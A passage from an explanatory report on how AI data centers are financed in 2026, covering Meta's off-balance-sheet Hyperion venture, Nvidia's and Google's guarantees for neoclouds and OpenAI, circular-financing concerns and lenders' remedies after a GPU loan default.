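A company that consolidates a vehicle like this one reports the vehicle's debts as its own. American accounting rules, as Deep Quarry describes them in *Beyond the hype*, require this when the company both directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits.

Meta could clearly bear large losses, so its case depends on showing that it does not control the venture. It argues that the decisions that most affect the venture are about finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and that it has no power over those decisions. Meta manages the construction and the property but does not consider these the most important activities.

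The leases and the guarantee stay off Meta's balance sheet for other reasons. Meta will record the leases only when they begin in 2029, and will count renewals only once they are reasonably certain. It would record the guarantee as a liability if it thought a payment was probable, but it says no payment is.

#### How much risk Meta kept

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, says these partnerships let the company reconsider its computing needs every four years, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026). That option is valuable if Meta's needs change while other companies still want data centers. Meta could then leave, the venture could find another tenant, and the guarantee might cost nothing.

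The structure protects Meta much less if demand falls across the industry. If Meta left the whole campus when the threshold was $25 billion and the market value had dropped to $15 billion, it would owe up to $10 billion. If Meta had built the campus itself for $27 billion, the same drop to $15 billion would have cost it $12 billion. The venture would have saved Meta about a sixth of that loss, and Meta's 20 percent stake in the venture would probably have lost value too.

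The rating agencies disagree about whether to count the guarantee as debt. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. But a slump that made Meta want to leave would also lower that value. In February 2026, David Gonzales of Moody's said the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction", and the agency said it might adjust its debt figures for hyperscalers. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but listed it among the hardest judgments in its audit.

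The critics are right that Meta kept much of the risk, and the bonds' high rating depends on this. Meta may still have followed the accounting rules, because a company can bear most of a vehicle's losses without controlling it. But the guarantee belongs in any estimate of what Meta might owe. Meta puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, which includes the guarantee, the first four years of rent, its investment so far and its future contributions. This is far more than the venture's original budget of $27 billion, although Meta would use the campus in return for the rent. ArentFox Schiff reports that in July 2026 Meta raised its estimate of the campus's cost to more than $50 billion, so Meta's exposure could grow if it finances the expansion the same way.

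### The deals that followed in 2026

The largest comparable bond sale of 2026 appears to be the $14 billion of notes for a campus in Michigan that Oracle has leased. Meta's venture with BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, raised slightly less, but its structure is much closer to Hyperion's. KBRA (2026) rated the Michigan notes, and Meta (2026) announced the El Paso terms.

| | Hyperion | Michigan | El Paso |
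| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | October 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $14 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Owners | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Related Digital and Blackstone | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Tenant | Meta | Oracle | Meta |
| Lease | Four years, with options up to 20 | Long enough to repay the notes without renewal | Four years, with options up to 20 |
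| Initial guarantee threshold | About $28 billion | — | About $13 billion |
| Rating | A+ (S&P) | BBB (KBRA) | A+ (S&P, preliminary), AA- (Fitch, expected) |

In both Meta deals, the guarantee threshold starts slightly above the amount of debt, so the parties probably set it to protect the bondholders. S&P rated the El Paso notes one step below Meta because the investors have no direct claim on the campus. Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) reports that El Paso's interest rate was higher than Hyperion's, as AI companies issued large amounts of new debt.

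The Michigan notes rely on a longer commitment from a weaker tenant. The tenant, Oracle, must pay all the operating costs of the 974 MW campus and has few ways to withhold rent or leave. KBRA expects income to average 1.14 times the debt payments, a smaller margin than the 1.35 times that CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 requires. GPU lenders need a larger margin because a neocloud's income varies with the service it provides, while Oracle owes nearly fixed rent.

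Both kinds of bond can lose value if the tenant's credit weakens. S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026, two months after KBRA rated the Michigan notes, as PPC Land reported. S&P also lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative in the autumn, according to *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026). If S&P downgrades Meta, the Hyperion and El Paso bonds would probably be downgraded too.

### Getting power and permits

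A finished building earns little without electricity. Cleary Gottlieb cites an estimated American power shortfall of 45 gigawatts through 2028, about as much as 45 campuses the size of the one in El Paso would use. The firm says a new data center can take multiple years to get power. It also gives a figure of five years for a grid connection, but that probably describes power plants, whose owners also have to apply to join the grid, so it is only an indirect guide to data center waits.

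Some developers build their own power supply, as Nexus is doing with a gas-fired plant in Hubbard. Cleary Gottlieb expects natural gas to be the main power source for new data centers over the next five years but warns that air permits delay gas plants in many places. Some developers finance the plant and the building separately, borrowing from lenders experienced in power projects for the plant and from real estate lenders for the building. Each group can then judge the asset it understands, but both depend on the other project being ready on time, because otherwise the plant may have no buyer for its electricity and the data center may have no tenant.

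New York's July 2026 permit pause probably hurts owners and lenders who have already paid for land the most, because construction lenders usually wait for the main permits before committing. The Michigan developers, for instance, had all their key permits before KBRA rated the notes. Other governments may follow. Cleary Gottlieb reports that 40 mayors around the world have endorsed a pact to restrict resource-intensive data centers.

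### What a delay costs

In the $2.2 billion example, interest on the construction loan at 7 percent is about $108 million a year once the owners have drawn all of it. If power arrives a year late, the owners have to pay this interest themselves, because the tenant is not yet paying the $190 million of rent. The interest equals 16 percent of their original investment, and they may also have to pay contractors to stay longer.

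The loss is much larger if the lease lets the tenant cancel. The owners then have a building made to one company's design, a debt of $1.54 billion and no rent. If a new tenant pays 20 percent less, or $152 million a year, the rent would support only about $1.3 billion of permanent debt on the earlier terms. The owners would need another $245 million to repay the construction loan. They might also have little time left to raise that money, because the search for a tenant uses up part of the loan's three to five years.

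If a hyperscaler had promised to back the first tenant's lease, the owners could lose that support too.

Lenders ask for several protections against these losses:

- **Completion guarantee.** The sponsor promises to finish the building and pay for cost overruns. The Related Companies gave a limited guarantee of this kind for Michigan.
- **Carry guarantee.** The sponsor pays the interest during construction and until the tenant's rent can cover it.
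- **Contingency budget.** The Michigan project set aside about 12.4 percent of its budget for unexpected costs. KBRA estimates that replacing the contractor would cost 7 to 13 percent of the maximum building price, so that problem alone could use up most of the reserve.
- **Fixed rent date.** The tenant starts paying on an agreed day whether or not the building is ready, as Meta must at Hyperion.
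- **Later cancellation date, or none.** The tenant can leave only if the building is very late. Oracle cannot cancel its Michigan leases for late delivery at all, and the construction schedule leaves substantial time before the lease deadlines.
- **Limits on rent cuts.** If the grid supplies too little power, the rent falls in proportion and only up to a cap, and the tenant cannot leave.

Clifford Chance also suggests that tenants pay full rent during a power shortage and receive any credit only after the landlord has paid its lenders, so the credit comes out of the owners' profit.

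A fixed rent date from a company like Meta is the strongest of these protections. A sponsor's guarantee depends on the sponsor's ability to pay, and a developer with several late projects could face claims on all of them at once.

### Fifteen-year leases and three-year customers

A neocloud may sign a 15-year lease on a building while its customers' contracts last from a few hours to several years, according to CRE Daily. The contracts behind CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5, for example, average about three years.

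If a neocloud rented the building in the example for 15 years at $190 million a year, it would owe $2.85 billion. Three-year customer contracts would cover the first $570 million. The neocloud would have to pay the other $2.28 billion from contracts it had not yet signed, and it would probably have to replace its chips at least twice to win them.

The mismatch is a bigger problem for the landlord's lenders than for the GPU lenders, because the landlord still owes far more when the first customers can leave after three years. By then, the operator in the earlier GPU example would have repaid 62 percent of its $700 million loan. The landlord, which has 15 years to repay, would have repaid only about 14 percent of its $1.62 billion loan.

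Dave Ferdman of Primary Digital Infrastructure told an industry conference that interest rates on neocloud deals are 275 to 325 basis points above investment-grade benchmarks. On $1.62 billion, that would add $45 million to $53 million to the first year's interest. The building in the example has only about $23 million a year left after its debt payments, so the landlord would have to charge higher rent or borrow less. Lenders may also require collateral upfront or a guarantee from an investment-grade company such as Google, which has backed some neocloud leases.

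CRE Daily compares neoclouds to WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented them out for short periods. Neoclouds have similar contracts, but their landlords may have a better chance of finding a new tenant than WeWork's did. While power is scarce, a hyperscaler might take over a building that already has it, perhaps at a higher rent. The landlord would be in a weaker position if hyperscalers had already built enough capacity of their own, which would also take customers away from the neocloud.

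## Guarantees from chip makers and cloud companies

Neoclouds and AI developers without an investment-grade rating often can't borrow or rent a building unless a financially stronger company promises to pay if they don't. Lenders call this promise a backstop. The guarantor usually pays nothing upfront, and in exchange for the guarantee it may get shares, more chip sales or space for its own equipment.

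Backstops cover different risks. A lease guarantee covers rent that the tenant misses. A capacity guarantee commits the guarantor to buy computing time that other customers don't buy. A residual value guaranty, like the one Meta gave for Hyperion, pays out if a property is worth less than an agreed amount.

| | Google for Fluidstack | Nvidia for CoreWeave | Nvidia for SB Energy | Nvidia's financing platforms |
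| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | August–September 2025 | September 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026, preliminary |
| What the guarantor covers | Part of the rent at two former miners' sites | Capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell | Part of the cost of data centers and power for OpenAI | Part of the residual value of some projects |
| Size | $4.6 billion | $6.3 billion at first | Up to $105 billion | Up to 25% of a project, or $125 billion in all |
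| What the guarantor gets | Share warrants | A customer that can afford more chips | A campus reserved for its chips | More customers that can afford its chips |

### Google's cover for Fluidstack's leases

Fluidstack is a neocloud that rents data centers from former cryptocurrency miners, among others. In August 2025 it signed ten-year leases for more than 360 MW at TeraWulf's campus in western New York. TeraWulf expected about $6.7 billion in revenue from the leases, but Fluidstack was a young company with no public credit rating. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations.

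TeraWulf paid for Google's guarantee with warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. The warrants cover about 73.5 million shares, or roughly 14 percent of the company. At $10 a share, those shares would be worth $735 million, or 23 percent of the amount guaranteed, before subtracting whatever Google had to pay to exercise the warrants. That would be a high fee in cash. Warrants cost TeraWulf no cash while it is building, but they dilute its other shareholders.

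Google made a similar agreement in September 2025 for Fluidstack's ten-year lease at a Cipher Mining site in Texas. Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of the lease obligations and received warrants for about 24 million shares, or 5.4 percent of Cipher. Google may also have wanted somewhere to put its own AI chips, since The Information reported that month that Fluidstack would host them in New York.

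The guarantees helped the landlords sell bonds. In October 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of secured notes, the same amount Google had guaranteed. Cipher sold $1.4 billion in November, which also matched the guaranteed amount.

Even with Google's promise, TeraWulf pays far more to borrow than Google does. The TeraWulf notes pay 7.75 percent and are rated below investment grade. Investors still had to trust TeraWulf to finish the buildings, because until a tenant receives a building, it normally owes no rent, and so the guarantor owes nothing. The notes also fall due in 2030, with about half the lease term remaining, so TeraWulf may have to refinance part of the debt.

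### Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity

In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Through April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity covered by the order that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. As under its other contracts, CoreWeave has to deliver a working service to be paid.

This kind of promise addresses the risk that a customer leaves before the operator has repaid its loan. But $6.3 billion over six and a half years is only about $80 million a month, enough to rent about 45,000 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour. That is a little more than two clusters like the one in the earlier loan example. CoreWeave has $11.0 billion of principal due in 2027 alone, so the order could help with a few weak contracts but not replace its largest customers.

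Nvidia has since made the same kind of promise to other companies on a larger scale. Its quarterly report for July 2026 describes $36 billion of agreements with "AI clouds", Nvidia's term for neoclouds and similar firms (Nvidia, 2026). These firms buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity from them, typically for six years. If another customer offers more, the AI cloud can take the capacity back and sell it to that customer, which reduces Nvidia's commitment.

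Nvidia may also receive a share of what those other customers pay, so it could earn money when it sells the chips and again when customers rent them. But if rents collapse, Nvidia has to pay for computing that it may not be able to use or resell, a risk it acknowledges.

### Nvidia's guaranty for OpenAI's campus in Ohio

SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, is building a campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, partly on a former uranium enrichment site. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the planned size as 8 gigawatts of computing, about 40 times that of the 200 MW campus described earlier.

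In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia was considering a backstop for the whole campus. In August, Nvidia agreed to a limit of $105 billion, which was $145 billion less than reported (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). Much of the difference is because the guarantees cover only the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia can choose to support the rest, which would raise its limit to nearly $200 billion at the same rate per gigawatt.

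#### When Nvidia has to pay

Nvidia published the form of the guaranty with its quarterly report. A claim would go through these steps:

1. OpenAI's subsidiary becomes insolvent, or misses certain payments under the lease and neither it nor Nvidia makes them up in time.
2. SB Energy has the right to end the lease, intends to do so, and notifies Nvidia.
3. Nvidia checks the claim and pays certain costs in the meantime.
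4. Nvidia takes over the lease, has SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer, or lets the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.
5. If Nvidia does not take over the lease, it pays SB Energy's "Covered Loss Amount", if there is one.

Nvidia redacted the formula for that amount. Suppose it works like Meta's guarantee and one of the nine data centers has a guaranteed value of $11.7 billion, an equal share of the total. If SB Energy could sell the building for only $8 billion, Nvidia would owe about $3.7 billion.

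Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, emphasizes that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. That is broadly right about the final payment, but the guaranty is still tied to OpenAI. Only a default or insolvency on OpenAI's side triggers it, and Nvidia describes its obligation as "defined portions of lease and power payments".

Lenders get the least help during construction. Each guaranty generally takes effect when its lease begins, and SB Energy cannot collect the covered loss until the data center is ready for service. Nvidia expects the first data center to open in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. If OpenAI failed in 2027, most of the protection would not yet exist. The form does define a payment for termination before a building is ready, but the details are redacted. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells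 out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way.

Lenders could also lose a guaranty's protection later, because it ends if OpenAI reaches an agreed credit rating. The published terms do not reinstate it if the rating then falls. SB Energy must generally pursue OpenAI's parent guarantee and any insurance at the same time as it claims from Nvidia. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for some losses, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

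#### Whether the guaranty covers the chips

The guarantee almost certainly doesn't cover Nvidia's chips. The published form defines the guaranteed value as "data center, power, and transmission related costs", and Nvidia describes the whole arrangement as support for land, power and shell. However, no clause in the form excludes the chips by name, and the redacted formula leaves a little room for doubt.

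The limit is about $25 million per megawatt, roughly twice Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a building and its grid connection. The campus needs its own power generation, and the guaranties cover part of the power payments over 20 years, so the higher figure does not show that the limit includes servers.

A lender that financed OpenAI's servers in Ohio would therefore have no claim under this guaranty if OpenAI defaulted. Nvidia has promised to support the value of the part of the campus that should last longest, but not the resale price of its own chips.

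#### What Nvidia gets

The campus must use Nvidia's computing systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent, one generation would produce $113 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, which exceeds Nvidia's maximum liability under the guaranties.

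That comparison makes the deal look better than it is. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand in 2026, so it might have sold many of the same chips to someone else without giving a guarantee. OpenAI is also unlikely to buy a second or third generation if it gets into enough trouble to trigger the first payment.

Exclusivity could also make a default more expensive for Nvidia. A replacement tenant that wanted to run Google's or Amazon's chips might have to look elsewhere, unless Nvidia made an exception. With fewer possible tenants, the buildings could sell for less, and Nvidia would owe more of the difference.

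### The $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The money would come from outside investors over time. The financial firms would decide which projects to fund, and Nvidia's customers would use the money to build data centers or get access to chips.

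In some cases, Nvidia may support the residual value of up to 25 percent of a project. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, described this as an option to backstop up to $125 billion (Babu and Binnie, 2026, *Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion*). Unlike the Ohio guaranty, which excludes the chips, this support would probably cover them, because Nvidia justifies it by arguing that its computing equipment holds its value and that other customers can reuse it.

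Suppose Nvidia guaranteed that the $1 billion cluster in the loan example would be worth at least $250 million after three years. If the customer left at that point and the servers sold for $150 million, Nvidia would pay the $100 million difference. The lenders, who would still be owed $265 million, would lose $15 million instead of $115 million. The real terms could be quite different, because Nvidia plans to negotiate them project by project.

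A guarantee from Nvidia protects lenders well if used chips lose value because Nvidia has released a much better one, since it may then be earning record profits and can easily pay. The guarantee is weaker if used chips lose value because demand for AI computing has fallen, since Nvidia's own sales would be shrinking at the same time.

The platforms still appeared preliminary in early December 2026, although SpaceX's chip lease may belong to one of them. Nvidia and the six firms signed memorandums of understanding in August, which Nvidia warned "may not lead to definitive agreements". The joint announcement, published by Brookfield among others, also describes final agreements as still to come. The $500 billion is a target, and lenders cannot yet rely on Nvidia's $125 billion.

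### How Nvidia reports what it might owe

Like Meta, Nvidia discloses the maximum it could owe under its guarantees instead of recording the full amount as debt. The State of AI notes that Nvidia reported the Ohio guarantees to investors under Item 2.03, the heading for new financial obligations, including those that stay off the balance sheet.

The notes to Nvidia's July accounts list these forms of support for customers and partners, including the Ohio guaranties signed in August:

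| Commitment | Maximum | What could make Nvidia bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio guaranties | $105.0 billion | OpenAI's subsidiary defaults after a lease begins |
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | The AI clouds cannot find other customers |
| Data center leases that Nvidia plans to pass on | $20 billion | Nobody takes over the leases |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | An AI cloud stops paying its landlord |
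| Total | $164.5 billion | |

Nvidia treats the $3.5 billion of lease guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when someone else defaults. It must estimate their current value every quarter and considers that value insignificant. The AI clouds have put $712 million in escrow to cover part of any loss.

Nvidia's guarantees are growing quickly. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts the most Nvidia could owe under guarantees alone at $118 billion in late October, up from $108.5 billion in August. The Ohio limit had not changed, so the other guarantees must have risen from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. If Nvidia also used its full $125 billion option under the financing platforms, the maximum would more than double.

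### Why a related guarantor protects lenders less

A guarantee fails only if the borrower defaults and the guarantor cannot pay either:

> chance that both fail = chance that the borrower defaults × chance that the guarantor fails when the borrower defaults

Traders call it wrong-way risk when a guarantor is more likely to be in trouble if the borrower defaults. The risk arises when the two companies depend on the same customers or the same industry, but not when they are unrelated.

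Suppose a lender would lose $250 million if the borrower defaulted and nobody else paid, and the chance of default is 10 percent.

| | Chance that the lender loses money | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guarantor | 10% | $25 million |
| Independent guarantor that fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | $0.25 million |
| Related guarantor that fails in 20% of the borrower's defaults | 2% | $5 million |

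The related guarantor's guarantee is still valuable because it removes 80 percent of the average loss, but it leaves the lender with twenty times as much risk as the independent guarantor's does.

The guarantor's credit rating would show only part of this difference, because it measures how likely the company is to fail but not whether it would fail at the same time as the borrower. A company that fails in 20 percent of the cases where the borrower fails must fail at least 2 percent of the time overall, so it should have a lower rating than one that fails 1 percent of the time. But if two guarantors both fail 1 percent of the time, and one fails only when the borrower does while the other fails independently, the lender's risk is 1 percent with the first and 0.1 percent with the second.

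#### Google and Nvidia compared

Google is the more independent of the two. Most of its revenue comes from advertising, which would continue if Fluidstack went bankrupt. Its operations generated about $125 billion in cash in 2024, so the $4.6 billion it guaranteed for TeraWulf and Cipher equals about two weeks of that. Google also sells AI computing and owns a stake in Anthropic, so a slump in AI would hurt it, but probably not enough to stop it from paying.

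Nvidia depends far more on the companies it supports. Data centers provided 93 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to figures in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia estimates that one AI research company, probably OpenAI, contributes a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments in July, many of which would lose value in an AI slump.

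The 20 percent in the example would still be much too high for Nvidia in 2026. Its operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July. At that rate, it could generate $105 billion in less than nine months, and it would probably have years to pay. If it took over OpenAI's leases, for example, it would pay rent over time instead of a lump sum. It could also cut share buybacks and dividends, on which it spent $28.1 billion in the October quarter.

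Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are a larger danger. They rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, more than three times the most it could owe under its guarantees. In a slump, Nvidia might have to pay for memory and factory capacity it no longer needed while OpenAI's landlord was also asking it for money. Some supply agreements allow Nvidia to cancel or delay orders, but it may have to pay extra to do so. A lender that relies on Nvidia's guarantee should therefore test whether Nvidia could pay after a sharp fall in sales, since its current cash flow comes from the boom.

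### The charge of circular financing

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier provides money or credit to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The supplier reports strong sales, but some of the demand exists only because of its own support. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and took large losses when many of those customers failed.

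In the Ohio project, Nvidia sells the chips, guarantees part of the tenant's obligations, and is investing $1.5 billion in the landlord, as Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Hong writes that the deal has raised concerns about artificial demand for chips, and Axios expected it to revive fears of a circular bubble that could threaten the wider financial system. Roytburg (2026) describes the August platforms as an attempt to have Wall Street keep paying for Nvidia's products.

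Nvidia's answer for Ohio is "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." For the platforms, it says outside investors will provide the money and judge each project for themselves, including its customers, cash flow and residual value.

The first answer is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but the critics are asking who bears the loss if it cannot. Nvidia also says that AI clouds and model developers lack investment-grade financing and that this could slow its revenue growth. So by Nvidia's own account, its support helps customers buy chips they might otherwise have to delay or give up.

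The stronger answer is that outside investors have good reason to turn down weak projects if they bear at least three-quarters of the residual-value risk. How careful they are will depend on which losses Nvidia takes. If Nvidia's 25 percent absorbs the first losses, investors could approve a fairly weak project and still expect their money back. They would have to examine each project more closely if Nvidia shares every loss in proportion.

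At most, roughly 24 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July could have come from cash it invested in other companies. According to its accounts, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on their shares in that period and had $177.8 billion of revenue. The limit assumes the companies spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips. The true share must be lower, because some of them do not buy chips and all have other expenses.

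But $1 billion of shares can help a company borrow several billion more, and a guarantee can do the same without Nvidia spending anything. It is impossible to tell from the accounts how many sales depended on such borrowing. The Ohio guaranties will mostly affect future sales. They cannot explain much of Nvidia's revenue so far, because the first data center there will not open until 2028 or later.

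## What lenders can do after a default

If a borrower stops paying and no guarantor covers the debt, the lenders have to recover their money from the collateral. They normally take control of the cash first. Then they can sell the cluster where it stands, remove the machines and sell them, or have another company run the servers. As of early December 2026, no lender had publicly done this with a large GPU cluster, so the steps below come from typical loan terms and general American law.

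### From the default to the bank accounts

1. The SPV misses a payment or breaks another promise, such as keeping its debt service coverage ratio above the minimum. Loan agreements usually allow a few days for late interest and about 30 days to fix many other breaches.
2. The lenders decide how to respond, usually by majority vote, and their agent notifies the SPV. They can stop further funding, charge extra interest or waive the breach.
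3. If they do not waive it, they can demand the whole balance at once. In the worked loan, the SPV would owe $497 million after 18 months instead of that month's $15.8 million.
4. The agent tells the bank to stop following the SPV's instructions. The lenders can also tell the customer to pay them directly.

These steps can take only days because they depend mainly on the bank and the customer. But if the lenders took the cash needed for power, space and staff, the servers would stop and the customer could withhold payment.

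The cause of the default affects what the lenders do next. If the operator is in trouble but the customer is still paying, the lenders have good reason to leave the servers running. The cluster in the worked example earns $22.1 million a month after operating costs, more than enough to cover the loan payment. If the customer has left, waiting is riskier because the chips lose value while they stand idle.

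### Who has to cooperate

| Choice | Who has to cooperate | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new operator runs the cluster | Customer, landlord, power supplier and staff | Service must resume before the customer can cancel |
| The lenders sell the running cluster | The same people, and a buyer | The buyer needs the building and power as well as the servers |
| The lenders remove and sell the servers | Landlord, movers and a buyer | The price is probably the lowest of the three |

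A customer that has signed a consent with the lenders may have to accept a qualified replacement operator. A customer that hasn't can try to bargain for a lower price. The landlord will usually want the overdue rent paid before it lets a new operator stay. In many leased buildings the landlord also buys the power, so paying the landlord keeps the servers on. Where it doesn't, the new operator needs its own agreement with the power supplier, which may ask for a deposit.

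Staff are harder to secure by contract, because lenders cannot force the old operator's engineers to work for a new one. Lenders can offer bonuses to people who stay, but they have to make the offer before those people find other jobs.

Lenders can gain control by taking over the SPV's ownership interests or by asking a court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who manages property for creditors. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) cites a New York office property case as a model. After a default on a $149 million mortgage, the lenders' trustee sued, had a receiver appointed and moved toward foreclosure. The firm expects data center lenders to do the same.

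Lenders can also act against the servers directly under Article 9. They may take equipment without a court order only if they can do so peacefully, which in a guarded data center means with the landlord's help. They may also disable the machines and sell them without moving them. The sale must be commercially reasonable, and the lenders must notify the borrower beforehand. Ten days' notice is normally enough between businesses. If the sale brings in more than the debt and the costs, the excess goes to any junior lenders and then to the SPV.

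Lenders who run the SPV's business themselves and abuse that control also risk equitable subordination, in which a bankruptcy court moves their claim behind those of other creditors. Appointing a receiver or an independent operator makes that less likely.

### The reported right to run xAI's cluster

McNulty reported that lenders on xAI's $5 billion debt could take over the Colossus cluster and rent it out. That report remains unconfirmed, and the debt is no longer outstanding, so the right would no longer matter.

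The package included loans and senior secured notes, and xAI intended to use the money for general corporate purposes, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026, two months before McNulty's article, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that lenders to xAI and the social network X had been told to expect full repayment. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs* confirms, citing SpaceX's filing, that SpaceX paid off those debts with a new bank loan.

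The reported right is still plausible. Article 9 lets a secured lender lease or sell collateral after a default, so lenders with a claim on the GPUs might not have needed a special clause.

Better evidence of a similar right comes from a chip lease. Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills"* (2025), which relays The Information, describes Valor's plan for an SPV that would buy chips for xAI's second Memphis site. The SPV could lease or sell the chips to other companies if xAI no longer needed them. But xAI owned the site, so after a default the SPV would need help from the same company that had failed to pay. Moving the chips would also be expensive. Investors planned to supply nearly 40 percent of the money as equity, compared with 10 to 20 percent in other recent data center deals. The extra equity would have better protected lenders against such costs.

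In 2026, xAI made the first Colossus site available to Anthropic after moving its own training to the newer one, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. This shows that another AI company will pay for a large cluster built for someone else. It is weaker evidence of what lenders could achieve after a default, because the owner was solvent and still had its staff. The base term was also only 180 days, too short to repay a large loan.

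### What bankruptcy changes

A bankruptcy filing in the United States triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from seizing the bankrupt company's property or collecting what it owes without the court's permission. The effect on GPU lenders depends on which company files.

| | Only the SPV is bankrupt | Only the parent is bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and customer contract | The lenders need the court's permission to take them | The lenders can usually take them |
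| Ownership interests in the SPV | The lenders can usually take them, because they belong to the parent | The lenders need the court's permission |
| The parent's staff and building leases | The parent can keep providing them | The parent can keep or drop its contracts |
| The parent's guarantee, if it gave one | The lenders can demand payment | The lenders join the parent's other creditors |

The easiest way for lenders to keep a cluster running is to take over the whole SPV. If the parent fails, that may be blocked even though the SPV itself is healthy. The lenders could still take the servers and the contract, but they would have to arrange the building and staff separately.

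#### Cash and protection during the stay

A bankrupt SPV cannot spend cash that is part of the lenders' collateral unless the lenders consent or the court approves. The court must also protect the lenders against a fall in the collateral's value, often by ordering monthly payments. But if the servers are worth much more than the debt, the court may decide that the extra value is enough protection for a while.

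The lenders and the SPV could also dispute whether the lenders' claim covers money the customer pays for service after the bankruptcy filing. A lender's claim generally does not extend to property a company acquires after it files, except for the proceeds of earlier collateral. The lenders would argue that the new payments are proceeds of the old contract, and the SPV could reply that it earned them with new work and electricity.

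#### Keeping or rejecting contracts

A bankrupt company can keep an ongoing contract if it makes up missed payments and shows that it can perform. It can also reject the contract, which leaves the other side with a damages claim that is usually unsecured. For a building lease, the company has 120 days to choose, and the court can extend this by 90 days. If the parent rejected its contract to operate the servers, the SPV would have to find a new operator.

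Bankruptcy can also help the lenders. The SPV can often sell its customer contract to a qualified buyer even if the contract forbids transfers, and the court can let the buyer take the servers free of old claims. The lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash.

A clause that lets the customer end the contract if the operator goes bankrupt is usually unenforceable when the company that signed the contract has filed for bankruptcy. If the SPV holds the contract and only its parent files, that protection probably does not apply, so keeping the SPV out of bankruptcy could allow the customer to leave.

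#### When a court looks past the structure

In *Owens Corning* (2005), the federal appeals court covering New Jersey and Delaware allowed courts to merge a parent with its subsidiaries in bankruptcy only if creditors had treated the companies as one beforehand, or if their affairs were so tangled that separating them would hurt all creditors. Lenders would usually keep their claim on the servers after a merger, but they would have to wait under the stay to enforce it. They could also lose the benefit of a separate guarantee, because the SPV and its guarantor would be one debtor.

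A more common danger is that the parent takes the SPV into bankruptcy with it. In 2009, the shopping mall owner General Growth Properties replaced some of its SPVs' independent managers, then took many SPVs into bankruptcy even though they could still pay their debts. The court allowed the filings. Lenders reduce this risk by requiring their approval of any new independent manager.

The parent's creditors could also argue that its sale of servers to the SPV was really a loan, or that the SPV paid too little for the servers. If a court agreed that the sale was a loan, the servers would belong to the parent and the stay would cover them. The lenders can prepare for this by filing a public notice against the parent as well as the SPV. A court deciding whether a lease is really a loan does not have to follow the company's accounts, so it could treat a Valor lease as a true lease even though SpaceX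 recorded it as debt.

### How much the lenders would recover

After 18 months, the SPV in the worked loan owes $497 million on servers that cost $1,000 million. The lenders get their principal back if selling the servers brings in about half their original cost after expenses. The last column of the table is based on assumed expenses of $30 million for removal, testing, transport and lawyers.

| Sale price, as a share of cost | Proceeds | Compared with the debt | After $30 million of expenses |
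| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $600 million | $103 million more | $73 million more |
| 50% | $500 million | $3 million more | $27 million short |
| 35% | $350 million | $147 million short | $177 million short |

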